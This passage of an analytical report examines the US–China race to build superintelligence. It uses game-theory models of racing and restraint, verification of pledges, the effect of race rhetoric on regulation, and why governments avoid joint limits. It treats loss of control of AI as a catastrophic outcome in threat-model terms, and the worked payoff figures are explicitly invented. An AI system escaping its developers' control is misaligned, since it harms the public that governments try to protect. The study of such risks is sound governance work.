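- **Both race:** −1,000q for each, because they are equally likely to win and the gains and losses cancel out.

The numbers are invented, but they show how the game changes with the danger.

| Chance of losing control | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Result |
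|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 5%, q = 10% | 0 | 45 | −145 | −100 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| p = 10%, q = 15% | 0 | −10 | −190 | −150 | Assurance game |
| p = 20%, q = 50% | 0 | −120 | −280 | −500 | Restraint is always better |

At the lowest risks, a state gains 45 by racing if its rival holds back. If the rival races, the state loses 100 by racing and 145 by holding back. Racing is better either way, so both states race and lose 100 each, though each would have received 0 if both had held back.

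At the middle risks, racing against a restrained rival loses 10, so each state prefers to hold back if the other does. It would still race if its rival raced, because a payoff of −150 is better than −190. At the highest risks, a state should hold back even if its rival races, since joining in would raise the chance of disaster from 20% to 50%.

With these stakes, a state has no incentive to race against a restrained rival once p passes one in eleven, or about 9%. If loss of control were counted as a loss of 10,000, because it might mean extinction, a risk of about 1% would be enough to remove the incentive.

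The three cases differ only in the danger; the prize and the hostility between the two states are the same in each. Leaders act on their own estimate of the danger, so a president who expects a 5% risk faces a prisoner's dilemma even if the true figure is 20%. The two governments may also disagree, and one optimistic government can be enough to start a race. If Beijing believed the lowest figures and Washington the middle ones, China would race whatever America did, and America, knowing this, would race too.

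The example leaves out that real states are unequal, that there are more than two of them, and that companies develop most of the AI. It also ignores the risk of war and states' ability to race more or less carefully and to change course as they learn. It gives mutual restraint a value of zero, although states that forgo superintelligence also forgo any cures and economic growth it would have brought. It treats each state as a single decision-maker, when a president may care more about the next election than about the national payoff. The published models relax some of these assumptions.

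### When one state is ahead

The model closest to this example comes from Roussel and colleagues. Two states choose between racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing, which carries none. The authors chose 15% with the help of surveys of AI researchers. They then vary the size of the leader's lead, the advantage of winning, the cost of losing control and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. Four situations emerge:

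- Both states pause because they fear catastrophe more than they want to win.
- Both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Both would pause if they trusted each other, as in the assurance game.
- The leader pauses and the laggard races, because the laggard sees a small chance to overtake and does not fear loss of control enough.

The last situation resembles the one Vance described, but the leader is still competing. In this model, a state that pauses takes full precautions, which slow it down, but it can still win if its lead is large. Pausing is therefore closer to pacing than to a restraint pledge, which would take the state out of the contest.

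A stable pause is easier to reach when winning brings a smaller advantage, or when there is moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium looks limited now, but they think it is growing as experts and the public become more worried. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors, Anthony Aguirre and Risto Uuk, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

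### How careful the racers are

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) assume that everyone races and ask how careful the racers will be. In their model, n teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winning project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

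A team receives 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, while at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/µ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

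s = µ/(en)

If µ is at least en, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), which rises with the number of teams (n) and their enmity (e).

If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take bigger risks. If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. The leader cuts its precautions until the second team no longer finds it worthwhile to compete.

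Putting µ = 2 into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 12% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9% |

The last column uses the stakes from the worked example, where losing to a rival is 200 worse than winning and loss of control is 1,100 worse, so e is about 0.18. Two states that saw the stakes this way would be much more careful than two that thought losing to a rival was as bad as loss of control.

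More teams usually make a race more dangerous. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because an extra team then makes it less likely that a weak, reckless one will win.

The race is safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is, because a team that discovers a close rival has a reason to cut corners. That could be an argument against the exchanges between Washington and Beijing, but *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that openness can make a race safer or more dangerous. States that learn they are far apart may compete less, while those that learn they are close may drastically reduce safety. Public knowledge of everyone's capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless a small lead strongly affects who wins. The information in these models concerns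 capability, whereas inspectors checking a pledge would look for evidence that a state was keeping it, though they might also learn about its capability.

No team in *Racing to the Precipice* can drop out, so the model cannot be used to test a pledge to forgo superintelligence directly. A believable pledge by one of several states would be like removing a team from the model, which in most cases makes the remaining teams more careful.

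### Why a laggard might gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states that gradually learn about a risky technology, passing through three levels of knowledge. In each period, a state can deploy what it has or wait. A more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster, until a state reaches the top level and can deploy without risk. In the model, disaster is always worse than losing.

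One result is that safety research can raise the chance of disaster. In an example with fairly low enmity, one state is ahead of the other. If deploying the most powerful version available carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, neither state deploys it while the gap lasts. If research lowers that risk below about 17%, both deploy their most powerful versions, and the overall chance of disaster rises sharply. Further improvements then make the race safer.

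The same thing can happen in the worked example, where research that lowered the risks from 10% and 15% to 5% and 10% would turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Two states that had trusted each other to hold back would now race, and the chance of losing control would rise from zero to 10%.

Stafford and colleagues also find that a close race is not always the most dangerous kind. A laggard with little chance of winning, or little hatred of the leader, waits until it knows more. But a hostile laggard with a fair chance of winning may gamble on technology it barely understands, and the danger falls if it catches up. American chip controls could therefore make the world safer if they left China too far behind to try, or more dangerous if they left it resentful and still able to win. Stafford and colleagues caution against treating this as advice to widen or narrow the gap, and prefer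 reducing enmity, which never increases the danger in their model.

These results describe the best case, because where several outcomes are stable, Stafford and colleagues analyse the one with the least risk. Real governments might not reach it. Still, when enmity is low enough, both states in the model wait until the technology is safe, even without a treaty.

### Turning the case for racing against itself

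*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two assumptions that supporters of racing usually make: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their survival first.

If so, they argue, a rival that saw a superintelligence project nearing completion would have reason to attack its data centres or chip factories. A machine able to defeat great powers could also destroy the state that built it if that state lost control. Its abilities would have to grow extremely fast to give a decisive advantage, and control would be hardest during that growth. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the machine could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

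Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, which makes the situation an assurance game, where the only reason to race is fear that the other state will. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

That fear can be enough to make a state build superintelligence. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. It considers Chinese domination as bad as loss of control, so it builds despite the danger to humanity.

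Much of Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on what states want. If a government wants only security, mutual restraint provides most of what it would gain by winning, so even a small risk of disaster makes restraint attractive. A government that wants dominance for its own sake values winning more, as the states in the worked example do. If Trump means the Action Plan's talk of dominance literally, Katzke and Futerman's security-seeking state does not describe the United States under him well.

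Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without a formal model. They cite a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind, much as some people during the Cold War said "Better dead than Red".

The worked example can represent such officials by setting the payoff for losing to the rival at −1,000, the same as for loss of control. A state would then always join a race that its rival had begun, however dangerous. But if the rival held back, the state would too once p passed 9%, because racing alone would risk the safety it already had. Fear of the rival therefore makes trust more important but does not rule out an agreement.

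### A lead as time for safety

The best argument for racing accepts that superintelligence is dangerous. If someone is going to build it, the builder should be the state most likely to be careful, and a comfortable lead gives a state time to be careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead to work on safety during the most dangerous stage. He proposed that once it was clear the United States would win, it should offer China and other rivals a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for accepting limits on the technology. Amodei's plan for pacing contains a milder version of the idea.

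The formal models partly support this. In *Racing to the Precipice*, when everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's precautions grow in proportion to its lead. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that a leader confident of winning may choose to pause. When two states are level, neither has a lead that would give it room to take precautions or pause.

But a lead gives researchers extra time only if the leading government is willing to shorten it by slowing down. Trump refused in September to slow down at all.

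The lead must also last. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies penetrated despite heavy security. Ord concludes that rivals would stay close behind, leaving the leader very little time at the end to make a powerful AI safe. American agencies accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which would shorten a lead in a similar way.

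Rendall and colleagues also doubt Aschenbrenner's plan because it requires China to accept America's terms without first going to war to stop the project. They admit, though, that it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an unproven technology. They add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator inside the United States.

Finally, people must be able to solve the control problem in the time available. Amadori and colleagues observe that those who expect the first superintelligence to bring dominance generally assume its operators can control it. If the extra year ends without a solution, the leader must either stop or take the gamble it had hoped to avoid.

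A government that sincerely holds this view could still promise that, while it remained safely ahead, it would not complete a superintelligence until people could reliably control it. This promise would fall short of a full restraint pledge because it would lapse if a rival came close, but it would commit the government to using its lead for the stated purpose.

### Checking a promise

The second argument for racing is that a state gains by breaking a pledge nobody can check. At the lowest risks in the worked example, a state that secretly raced while its rival kept the pledge would gain 45 and leave the rival with −145.

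Inspection could change this even without punishment. Suppose inspectors might catch a cheating state early enough for the other state to rejoin the race on equal terms. Cheating would then bring 45 if it went unnoticed and −100 if it was detected. Its expected payoff would turn negative once the chance of detection passed about 31%. If the cheating state built a head start before being caught, it would have more to gain, so detection would have to be more likely to deter it.

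In an assurance game, a state should hold back if it is confident enough that its rival will too, so Katzke and Futerman argue that verification could be far from perfect. The confidence required depends on the stakes. With their payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will. With the middle risks in the worked example, it needs to be more than 80% sure, because mutual restraint is only slightly better than racing alone and a state that wrongly trusts its rival loses a lot. Without inspections, few American officials would be 80% sure that China would hold back.

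Katzke and Futerman also draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspectors must see enough to confirm compliance without exposing a country's defences. Arms control works best when military and civilian uses of a technology are easy to tell apart and the technology is not widely used across the economy and the armed forces, and AI in general meets neither condition.

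Katzke and Futerman think that states could detect a superintelligence project. It would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and states could keep these separate from the computers their armed forces use. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and features built into chips could supply further evidence. This may be too optimistic, because AI companies now use their own models to develop better ones, so a path to superintelligence could look much like ordinary product development. Satellite images of a data centre cannot show what its computers are training.

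Checking could also become harder over time. Katzke and Futerman accept that more efficient methods, or training spread across many sites, could make a project easier to hide. Rendall and colleagues expect that algorithms will eventually improve so much that people could build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A verified agreement might therefore allow time for years of safety research, even if it didn't last indefinitely.

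Whether states accept limits on a technology depends on the terms as well as the technology itself. After the Second World War, the American Baruch Plan would have placed dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to research that Hatz reviews. China could see a freeze on AI the same way while it is short of chips.

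One remedy is to compensate the state that is behind. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard forgoes one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing because each side would lose something by leaving. But when the rewards of being first are high, it works only if the gap between the two states falls within a certain range. Under such a pact, Washington would have to share technology with China, but in November it further restricted China's access to chips.

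### What one state's pledge can change

An unconditional pledge by one state would have different effects at the three levels of risk. At the lowest level, the rival would keep racing, and the state that made the pledge would lose 145 instead of 100. The objection to acting alone is therefore sound here, at least in terms of national interest. But the chance of losing control would fall from 10% to 5%, so countries that were never going to win the race would be safer.

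At the middle risks, a pledge could end the race if the rival believed it, because racing against a restrained state no longer gives the higher payoff. If the rival did not believe it and raced, the state that kept its pledge would have a payoff 40 lower than if it had raced too. At the highest risks, each state should hold back in any case, so a pledge would require no further sacrifice and might reassure a rival that thought the danger was lower.

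It is hard to make a rival believe a pledge to forgo superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman consider a public statement a fairly weak commitment, because a government that breaks it mainly loses credibility. They doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh a threat to a state's survival.

A state can help in other ways without waiting for its rival. Rendall and colleagues want governments to pay for research on controlling AI and share the results, because no state benefits when its rival loses control. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research could also signal that a state does not want a race, though *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests that partial progress on safety might tempt both sides to go ahead.

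A conditional pledge would remove much of the objection to acting alone. Washington could promise to forgo superintelligence as long as Beijing did the same under agreed inspections, and it would remain free to race if China refused or was caught cheating. The main risk would be that China could cheat for some time before inspectors found out. The offer would also test whether China saw the danger the same way. Neither government can learn the other's view while each waits for the other to go first.

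## How race framing affects regulation and agreements

Two states can end up racing even if nobody calls it a race. In the game-theory models, the outcome depends on how each government ranks the possible results and what it expects its rival to do, and language can change both. An American official who has heard for years that China is racing to build superintelligence will probably expect China to break a promise not to build it, whatever Beijing intends.

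Critics of race framing describe four ways in which it could do harm beyond the rivalry itself:

- Politicians present regulation as a gift to the rival, which makes safety rules hard to defend.
- Governments afraid of tying their own hands more than the other side's reduce agreements to statements of principle.
- The rival hears the language, takes it as a threat and starts to race.
- Companies that gain from light regulation repeat the story until it seems obvious.

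### The warning of 2018

In 2017, Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and China set its AI goal for 2030. The next year, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of a real race from the dangers of talking about one. They argued that even if nobody was racing yet, the talk could help start a race and crowd out discussion of how to develop AI well.

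In *AGI*, a set of slides on racing and cooperating, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) listed contests between countries over researchers, business uses, emerging markets and military applications, and noted that competition can drive innovation. He described these as many different competitions, which is very different from a single race with one winner.

### Abiri's "Regulation Sacrifice"

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, gives the fullest account of the first two mechanisms. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that each month of extra speed helps national security more than removing any risk through oversight would. A government that believes this will try to win the race before it regulates.

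Some American politicians cite competition with China as a reason not to regulate AI. In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The same month, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, whose supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China. Democrats also wanted to stay ahead of China but argued that well-designed guardrails would help.

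Abiri sees a similar pattern in China, though he admits that the evidence there is more circumstantial. A 2023 draft of China's rules for generative AI would have required advance licences in all cases. The final version dropped this requirement but kept security assessments and political controls on content. Abiri also cites Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding that regulators held back ERNIE Bot, a chatbot made by the Chinese company Baidu, for about six months. China softened a strict draft but still regulated its developers more heavily than the United States did, so it is a poor example of a state sacrificing oversight for speed.

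As evidence of weak agreements, Abiri points out that the only binding commitment in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration was to meet again, and that the G7 countries made their reports on the risks of advanced AI voluntary. Trump and Xi's later dialogue fits the pattern. But governments that disagreed about the danger, or did not yet understand it, would also have produced vague declarations. Rivalry could also weaken agreements without any race language.

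The rest of his argument tests three assumptions on which the Regulation Sacrifice depends.

There is good evidence against a lasting lead in chatbots. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 and Chinese companies only $9.3 billion. These figures are weaker evidence about AI that can improve itself.

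Abiri argues that good rules can speed companies up rather than slow them down. Financial companies that tested products under supervision in a British scheme got approval 40% faster than usual. After American reforms that began in 1992, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. He accepts that bad rules are expensive, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, which added more than $50 billion a year to American banks' costs. His examples support testing and reporting requirements for AI, but not a pledge to forgo superintelligence, which is meant to stop companies from finishing a particular product.

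Contrary to the race framing, Abiri thinks that winning the AI race makes a country less safe. In his view, unregulated AI would first help adversaries with disinformation and cyberattacks, then put biological weapons within reach of small groups, and finally lead states to deploy AGI they could not control.

Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race and tries to show that deregulation is a bad way to compete in it. A politician could agree, keep talking about winning and still pass strict safety laws. Abiri shows that race language gives opponents of regulation a useful argument, but does not show how often that argument changes votes.

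### Ó hÉigeartaigh's "dangerous fiction"

Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* disputes the claim that America and China are racing to build AI that would give the winner lasting dominance. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he finds it plausible that AI will eventually make such an advantage possible. But he considers it a fiction that the two countries are already racing for it.

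This depends on Ó hÉigeartaigh's reading of China, whose official plans focus on adoption. In an essay for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, write that the race to AGI is among American companies, which use the fear of Chinese AGI to justify it. They say that in domestic policy, the companies argue that anything that slows them down risks a worse disaster from unsafe Chinese AGI, and that in foreign policy, the belief that the winner takes everything makes cooperation look foolish. They expect rivalry to continue, but think there is much more room for cooperation than Americans realise.

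His most serious criticism is that describing AI development as a race could create one. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson 2026), by two American law professors, explains how this might happen through the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look threatening to another, which responds in kind. Each new round of investment then seems to confirm that the race was real all along.

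The evidence that American language has this effect in China is thin. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is believable, but it is one person's impression. A year later Xi gave loss of control more prominence, so American race language had evidently not ended discussion of the subject in Beijing.

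The effects of American rhetoric are also hard to separate from those of American actions. Chip controls would alarm Chinese leaders even if the White House announced them in the mildest terms.

A clearer example of race language affecting how officials weigh danger comes from the United States. Arbel and Tokson report that when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the use of AI across military systems, he called military AI a race in which speed wins and concluded that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He knowingly accepted the risk that AI might not do what its makers intended, and gave the race as his reason. He may have wanted faster adoption anyway, but the argument gave him a public justification.

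### The companies that repeat the story

Much of the evidence about companies comes from research that Ó hÉigeartaigh carried out with three co-authors, one of whom wrote the Transformer article. It includes these cases:

- In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding, according to The New Yorker. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.
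- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.
- In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. It warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".
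- In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the Action Plan, and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

In its submission, Google asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Abiri notes that Google, too, described a global competition.

Some executives clearly believe the race framing, and it could be true even if their companies profit from it. Anthropic warned about China while asking for tighter export controls, which did not suit every American technology company. Critics of the framing also have funding connections. Transformer, which published an article criticising it, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The foundation also supported CSET and RAND, two research organisations that the article says appear to have shaped the Biden administration's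 thinking about racing China. The article is more credible because it criticises groups that share its funder.

The lobbying's effect is harder to show. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, as its opponents had asked, but his main stated objection was that the bill singled out the largest models without considering how risky their uses were, not that it would help China.

### What researchers have measured

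There is little direct evidence on how race language affects policy. *Strategic AI Governance* (2024) analysed the texts of national strategies using software that maps which words occur together, and reports that their leading themes include data, technology and government. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) counts 68 countries with AI strategies by the end of 2022 and notes that governments increasingly present AI as a source of national power. It also describes earlier comparisons of these strategies as limited in depth.

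Even counting how often race framing appears is difficult. *RheFrameDetect* (2021) presents a program that finds competitive language about AI in news articles. One of its examples is a sentence about the Chinese company iFlyTek beating American rivals in speech-processing contests. The sentence describes competition but doesn't imply a finish line or lasting dominance. A high count could therefore mean that writers often describe ordinary business rivalry. An accurate count still can't show whether a government would have acted differently if it had used other words.

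An experiment could show this by giving people different messages at random and comparing their answers. The nearest example is GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, an American survey from before ChatGPT in which researchers randomly assigned respondents to read different arguments about an AI arms race with China. The researchers concluded that communicating the dangers of such a race "requires explaining policy trade-offs", but they did not ask about forgoing superintelligence. No published experiment appears to have varied a race-with-China message and then measured support for a ban or a pause.

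*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that rivalry can lead to unsafe choices even without political rhetoric. In this laboratory experiment, pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the game would last. Unsafe choices depended not just on players' appetite for risk, but also on how they began, what their opponents did and fear of falling behind. However, the researchers presented the game as an AI race, so the result does not show how people would have played with the same payoffs and a different description.

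Opinion polls suggest that years of race language have not persuaded most Americans to give up safety rules. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 survey that made voters choose between stricter rules and staying ahead of China. A majority preferred stricter rules, even if China might take the lead. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes another poll in which guardrails had more support than leading China in technology, but a coalition of creative organisations that campaigns for responsible AI commissioned that poll.

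Many Americans want their country to lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of AI as a competition for dominance. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans said it was important for the country to be the AI leader, compared with 34% of Democrats. In an earlier survey of 1,040 Americans, reported by TIME, 63% wanted to outlaw exports of powerful models to potential adversaries such as China, and respondents also strongly favoured developing AI with guardrails, which suggests that people can see China as a rival and still want rules at home.

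*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a larger study, asked people in seven countries to choose between packages of AI rules. On average, they favoured safety over innovation and international rules over national ones. American and Chinese respondents did not share the preference for international rules, which is discouraging for a joint pledge, but the study did not test whether race language caused this difference.

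None of these surveys shows how the framing affects officials, who hear it far more often than most voters and are responsible for national security.

### Laws passed while Washington talked of winning

Race language does not reliably block regulation, since California and New York have both regulated frontier AI despite it. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, two months after the White House published "Winning the Race". The law requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that evades its developer's control and causes mass deaths or enormous damage. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

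These laws apply to the companies expected to win the race for America, several of them based in California. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, although the moratorium's supporters had relied heavily on the argument about competition with China.

But the race argument still had some force. SB 53 is milder than the vetoed SB 1047, and neither state forbids superintelligence. In December 2025 Trump, appealing to American dominance, ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. State legislators may find the argument easier to resist because they are not responsible for defending the country against China.

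Trump initially favored light federal regulation of AI, but by May 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cited reports that he was considering government oversight of new models. The voluntary reviews and the brief ban on two Anthropic models followed in June, though he kept talking about winning.

Officials have also used the race to justify restrictions. Transformer traces Biden's chip controls of October 2022 partly to a 2021 report by the National Security Commission on AI, an official body led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The commission warned about China's progress and recommended tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

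People who agree that there is a race can disagree about whether it calls for more or less regulation of trade. Biden's officials wanted to deny China chips so that America would reach AGI first. David Sacks thought America would win if the world ran on American technology, and argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. Each policy either holds China back or helps American companies sell more. A restraint pledge would hold American companies back too, so it is much harder to defend as a way of winning.

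Britain and the European Union used milder race language than the White House but also made no pledge to forgo superintelligence, so milder language is evidently not enough to produce one.

### Accurate description or self-fulfilling story?

Defenders of race language can reply that they are only describing what is happening, and many specialists agree that there is a race. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with RAND, the editors expect the race between the leading AI powers to intensify. One contributor, Sarah Kreps, argues that faster AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable. If the rivalry is real, telling officials to stop mentioning it would not remove the danger and would leave the public less informed.

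The reply is more convincing for some versions of the claim than for others. States clearly compete over AI. Hatz found in her review that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI has so many civilian uses, but accept that there could be an arms race in its military applications. It is much more doubtful that the competition has a finish line or that winning would bring permanent dominance, so an official who says "race" can be describing real competition while also implying things that nobody has established.

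According to Transformer, politicians kept using the word "race" even though the supposed finish line moved from AGI under Biden to exports of American technology under Trump. This suggests that they value the word for more than its accuracy.

Researchers could test the effect of race framing on congressional staff. They could give all the staff the same facts about Chinese AI, describe the situation to half of them as a race and to the other half as a shared danger, and ask whether America should accept a verified joint limit. Much stronger opposition from the first group would suggest that the framing affects their views beyond the facts, while similar answers would suggest that the facts matter more.

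If China made a serious offer to limit its AI development and allow inspections, American officials' reactions would reveal even more about their motives. Only an official who wants America to dominate regardless of what China does would have no reason to reconsider. China has not made such an offer, and the United States has not asked for one.

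## Calculation, disbelief or fear of looking weak

Washington and Beijing may have avoided proposing joint limits because each expects the other to cheat, because their leaders do not believe superintelligence is coming, or because whichever asks first could look like it is losing. A government would make no pledge in any of these cases, but its other behaviour would depend on the reason, and outsiders can observe some of it.

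### What each explanation predicts

A government acting on strategic calculation takes superintelligence seriously but judges that a pledge would do it more harm than good. It would probably refuse to go first, since a rival could exploit its restraint. It would probably also take an interest in verification, because good inspections would make a pledge less risky, and be willing to promise to stop if its rivals stop too. A RAND model of the race to AGI suggests that states will keep having reasons to speed up until they can coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each side knows the dangers and knows that the other side knows them. A calculating government would therefore want to discuss its fears with its rival.

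Disbelief means that officials do not expect superintelligence soon or do not think it is dangerous. Such officials would likely leave it out of their plans and dismiss it when asked. They might still want to inspect a rival's AI projects for other reasons, but they would not offer to give up something they regard as imaginary. Rendall and colleagues think this attitude is likely to be common, because policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may treat it as science fiction.

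Officials who fear looking weak avoid a pledge because rivals, voters or investors would read it as falling behind. Such officials can be expected to sound more worried in private than in public and to present safety measures as signs of strength. Hatz cites Barnhart's research on how prestige drove the Space Race, which may hold lessons for the rivalry between the United States and China. Voters are probably not the audience American officials fear most, since polls show majorities in favor of stricter rules.

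Some of this behaviour is much better evidence than the rest. Leaving superintelligence out of a national plan, for example, is weak evidence of disbelief. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of disbelieving governments would leave it out, and that 60% of calculating ones would too, because they would rather not advertise what they want or fear. If an observer first thought the two explanations equally likely and then read a plan that omits superintelligence, they should put the odds at only 3 to 2 in favour of disbelief.

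Suppose that 30% of calculating governments would make a conditional offer, but only 2% of disbelieving ones. A single offer would move the odds to 15 to 1 in favour of calculation. The lack of an offer would move them only to 7 to 5 in favour of disbelief, because most calculating governments would not make one either.

### The four powers compared

| Explanation | Prediction | United States | China | United Kingdom | European Union |
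|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Conditional offer to forgo superintelligence | None | None | None | None |
| Calculation | Interest in verification | Some: Bessent wants to exchange testing practices | Some: state media want proof that American companies face audits | Yes: one of Burnham's guardrails | Yes: joint work with partners |
| Calculation | Refusal to go first | Yes | Implied | Yes, because acting alone would achieve little | Not stated |
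| Disbelief | Main plans omit superintelligence | Yes | Yes, as a goal | The 2025 growth plan's aims do not require it | Yes, though AGI appears twice |
| Disbelief | Officials dismiss it | Several did in 2025 and September 2026 | No, though a spokesperson criticised "fear-mongering" | No, but ministers stressed expert disagreement | No |
| Fear of looking weak | Private worry beside public confidence | Little evidence | Unknown: leaders discuss AI behind closed doors | Possibly in 2025; Burnham now worries in public | No: von der Leyen worries in public |
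| Fear of looking weak | Safety presented as strength | Yes: Bessent calls America's lead a defence | Yes: Xi promises both speed and stability | Yes: Kyle renamed the Institute after security | Little |

Strategic calculation does not easily explain the empty first row, because such an offer has little downside unless the others accept it. A calculating government might still keep quiet because seeming eager could weaken its bargaining position, or because it worries that its rival would accept in principle and then spend years arguing about inspections. Officials may also have raised the idea in secret. But neither Trump nor Xi has publicly asked what the other would want in return for restraint, which is a natural first question for anyone who wants a deal.

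Refusing to go first is only limited evidence of calculation, because a government that feared looking weak would also refuse. Britain refused on the grounds that acting alone would not work. This is an argument about results, so it helps to distinguish calculation from fear. Together with Britain's interest in verification, it makes calculation a better explanation for Britain than for the other three.

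In China, Xi's warnings about loss of control are evidence against outright disbelief, though specialists are unsure whether he means the same thing as Western campaigners. The conditions that Chinese state media set for talks suggest calculation. Yet China's statements would look much the same if its leaders were simply more interested in factories and had never seriously considered whether to renounce superintelligence. That would be indifference rather than disbelief, because they would not have reached a view.

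Von der Leyen has openly admitted that Europe is weak in frontier models, and she used the admission to argue for more investment. A leader who mainly feared looking weak would hardly admit this, so a desire to catch up explains her position better.

The United States fits several explanations, partly because its officials disagree. Vance's answer to Douthat reflected calculation, while Kratsios's dismissal of existential risk reflected disbelief. Trump has used both arguments. The administration's conduct is also hard to reconcile with a firm belief that the first superintelligence will decide everything. Rendall and colleagues cite its loosening of chip controls. They add that in early 2025 Trump's cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency targeted all probationary federal employees for dismissal, including most of the government's AI staff. The cuts were indiscriminate, so they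 are weak evidence of anyone's view of AI, but a president who expected a decisive contest over superintelligence would probably have exempted the people who understood it.

Officials in the same government may also oppose a pledge for different reasons, which makes one less likely than any single explanation suggests. If the president doubts the danger, the national security adviser distrusts China and the treasury secretary worries about investors, a Chinese offer of inspections would address only the adviser's objection and leave the other two opposed.

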